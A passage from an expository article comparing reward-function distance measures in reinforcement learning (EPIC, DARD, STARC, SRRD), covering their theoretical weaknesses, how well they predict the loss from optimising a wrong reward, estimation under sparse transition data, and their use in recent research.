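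Skalse and colleagues reply that a developer can calculate STARC with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, which only requires samples from that environment, not a formula for T. But a developer who doesn't yet know where the reward will be used can't do this. For them, it is an advantage that EPIC counts two rewards as equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies under every dynamics.

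EPIC can overstate differences even for that purpose. The two rewards in Skalse and Abate's example, which give 1 and 0.5 in opposite cases, rank all policies alike under every dynamics, yet their EPIC distance is about 0.36 with γ = 0.9 and equal weights. No distance that ignores the dynamics can guarantee that a large distance means a large loss. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so if the rewards don't depend on the action, all policies have the same return under each reward, however different the rewards are.

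Skalse and colleagues also prove that the EPIC distance can be too small. In the first environment, let R₁ be 1.01 when a leads from state 1 back to state 1 and −0.99 when it leads to state 2, and let R₂ be 0.99 and −1.01 for the same transitions. The EPIC distance is about 0.008, but the expected reward for a is 0.01 under R₁ and −0.01 under R₂, so the rankings are opposite. An agent trained on R₂ loses 0.05 in total return under R₁ from a random start. This loss is small relative to rewards of about 1, the comparison used in Gleave and colleagues' bound, but STARC compares it with the most the agent could have gained by choosing well, which is also 0.05.

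### How well the distances predict losses

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how strongly each distance correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that measures size in the same way. Measuring size with absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of size measure mattered much more for EPIC's canonical rewards, where one combination cut the correlation to 0.052.

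STARC is harder to estimate in large environments. In a test on Reacher, sampling gave a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The copy still had the smallest estimated distance from the true reward, followed by a reward with a second target, a random reward and the negative of the true reward.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that estimating V^π can take about as much work as training a policy, which comparing rewards directly is supposed to avoid. They focus on the problem that data usually covers few of the transitions EPIC and DARD need. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400. In a small simulation where the reward was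 pure shaping plus a constant, EPIC's canonical value for one step should always have been about zero, but its standard deviation was 7.36 when 77% of transitions were missing.

Their own distance, SRRD, adds correction terms based on transitions that do appear in the data. They used it to identify which agent a reward came from, in seven domains with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II game scores, for example, it was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. The experiment didn't test whether any of these distances predicts how much return an agent would lose by optimising a wrong reward.

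Researchers still rely on EPIC. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model, and *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses the distance as a training objective. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no overall correlation between EPIC distance and performance when methods repeatedly revised a reward function. The rank correlation with benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot tasks of MT10 and 0.08 on simulated MuJoCo tasks, though it reached −0.4 and 0.4 on individual tasks.

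Two known weaknesses of EPIC could explain this. The transitions came only from competent policies, and similarly narrow coverage made Mirage look almost identical to the true reward. A reward can also be far from the reference under EPIC and still train a good policy in the benchmark's environment. Using the benchmark's dynamics to remove redistribution would help only with the second problem.
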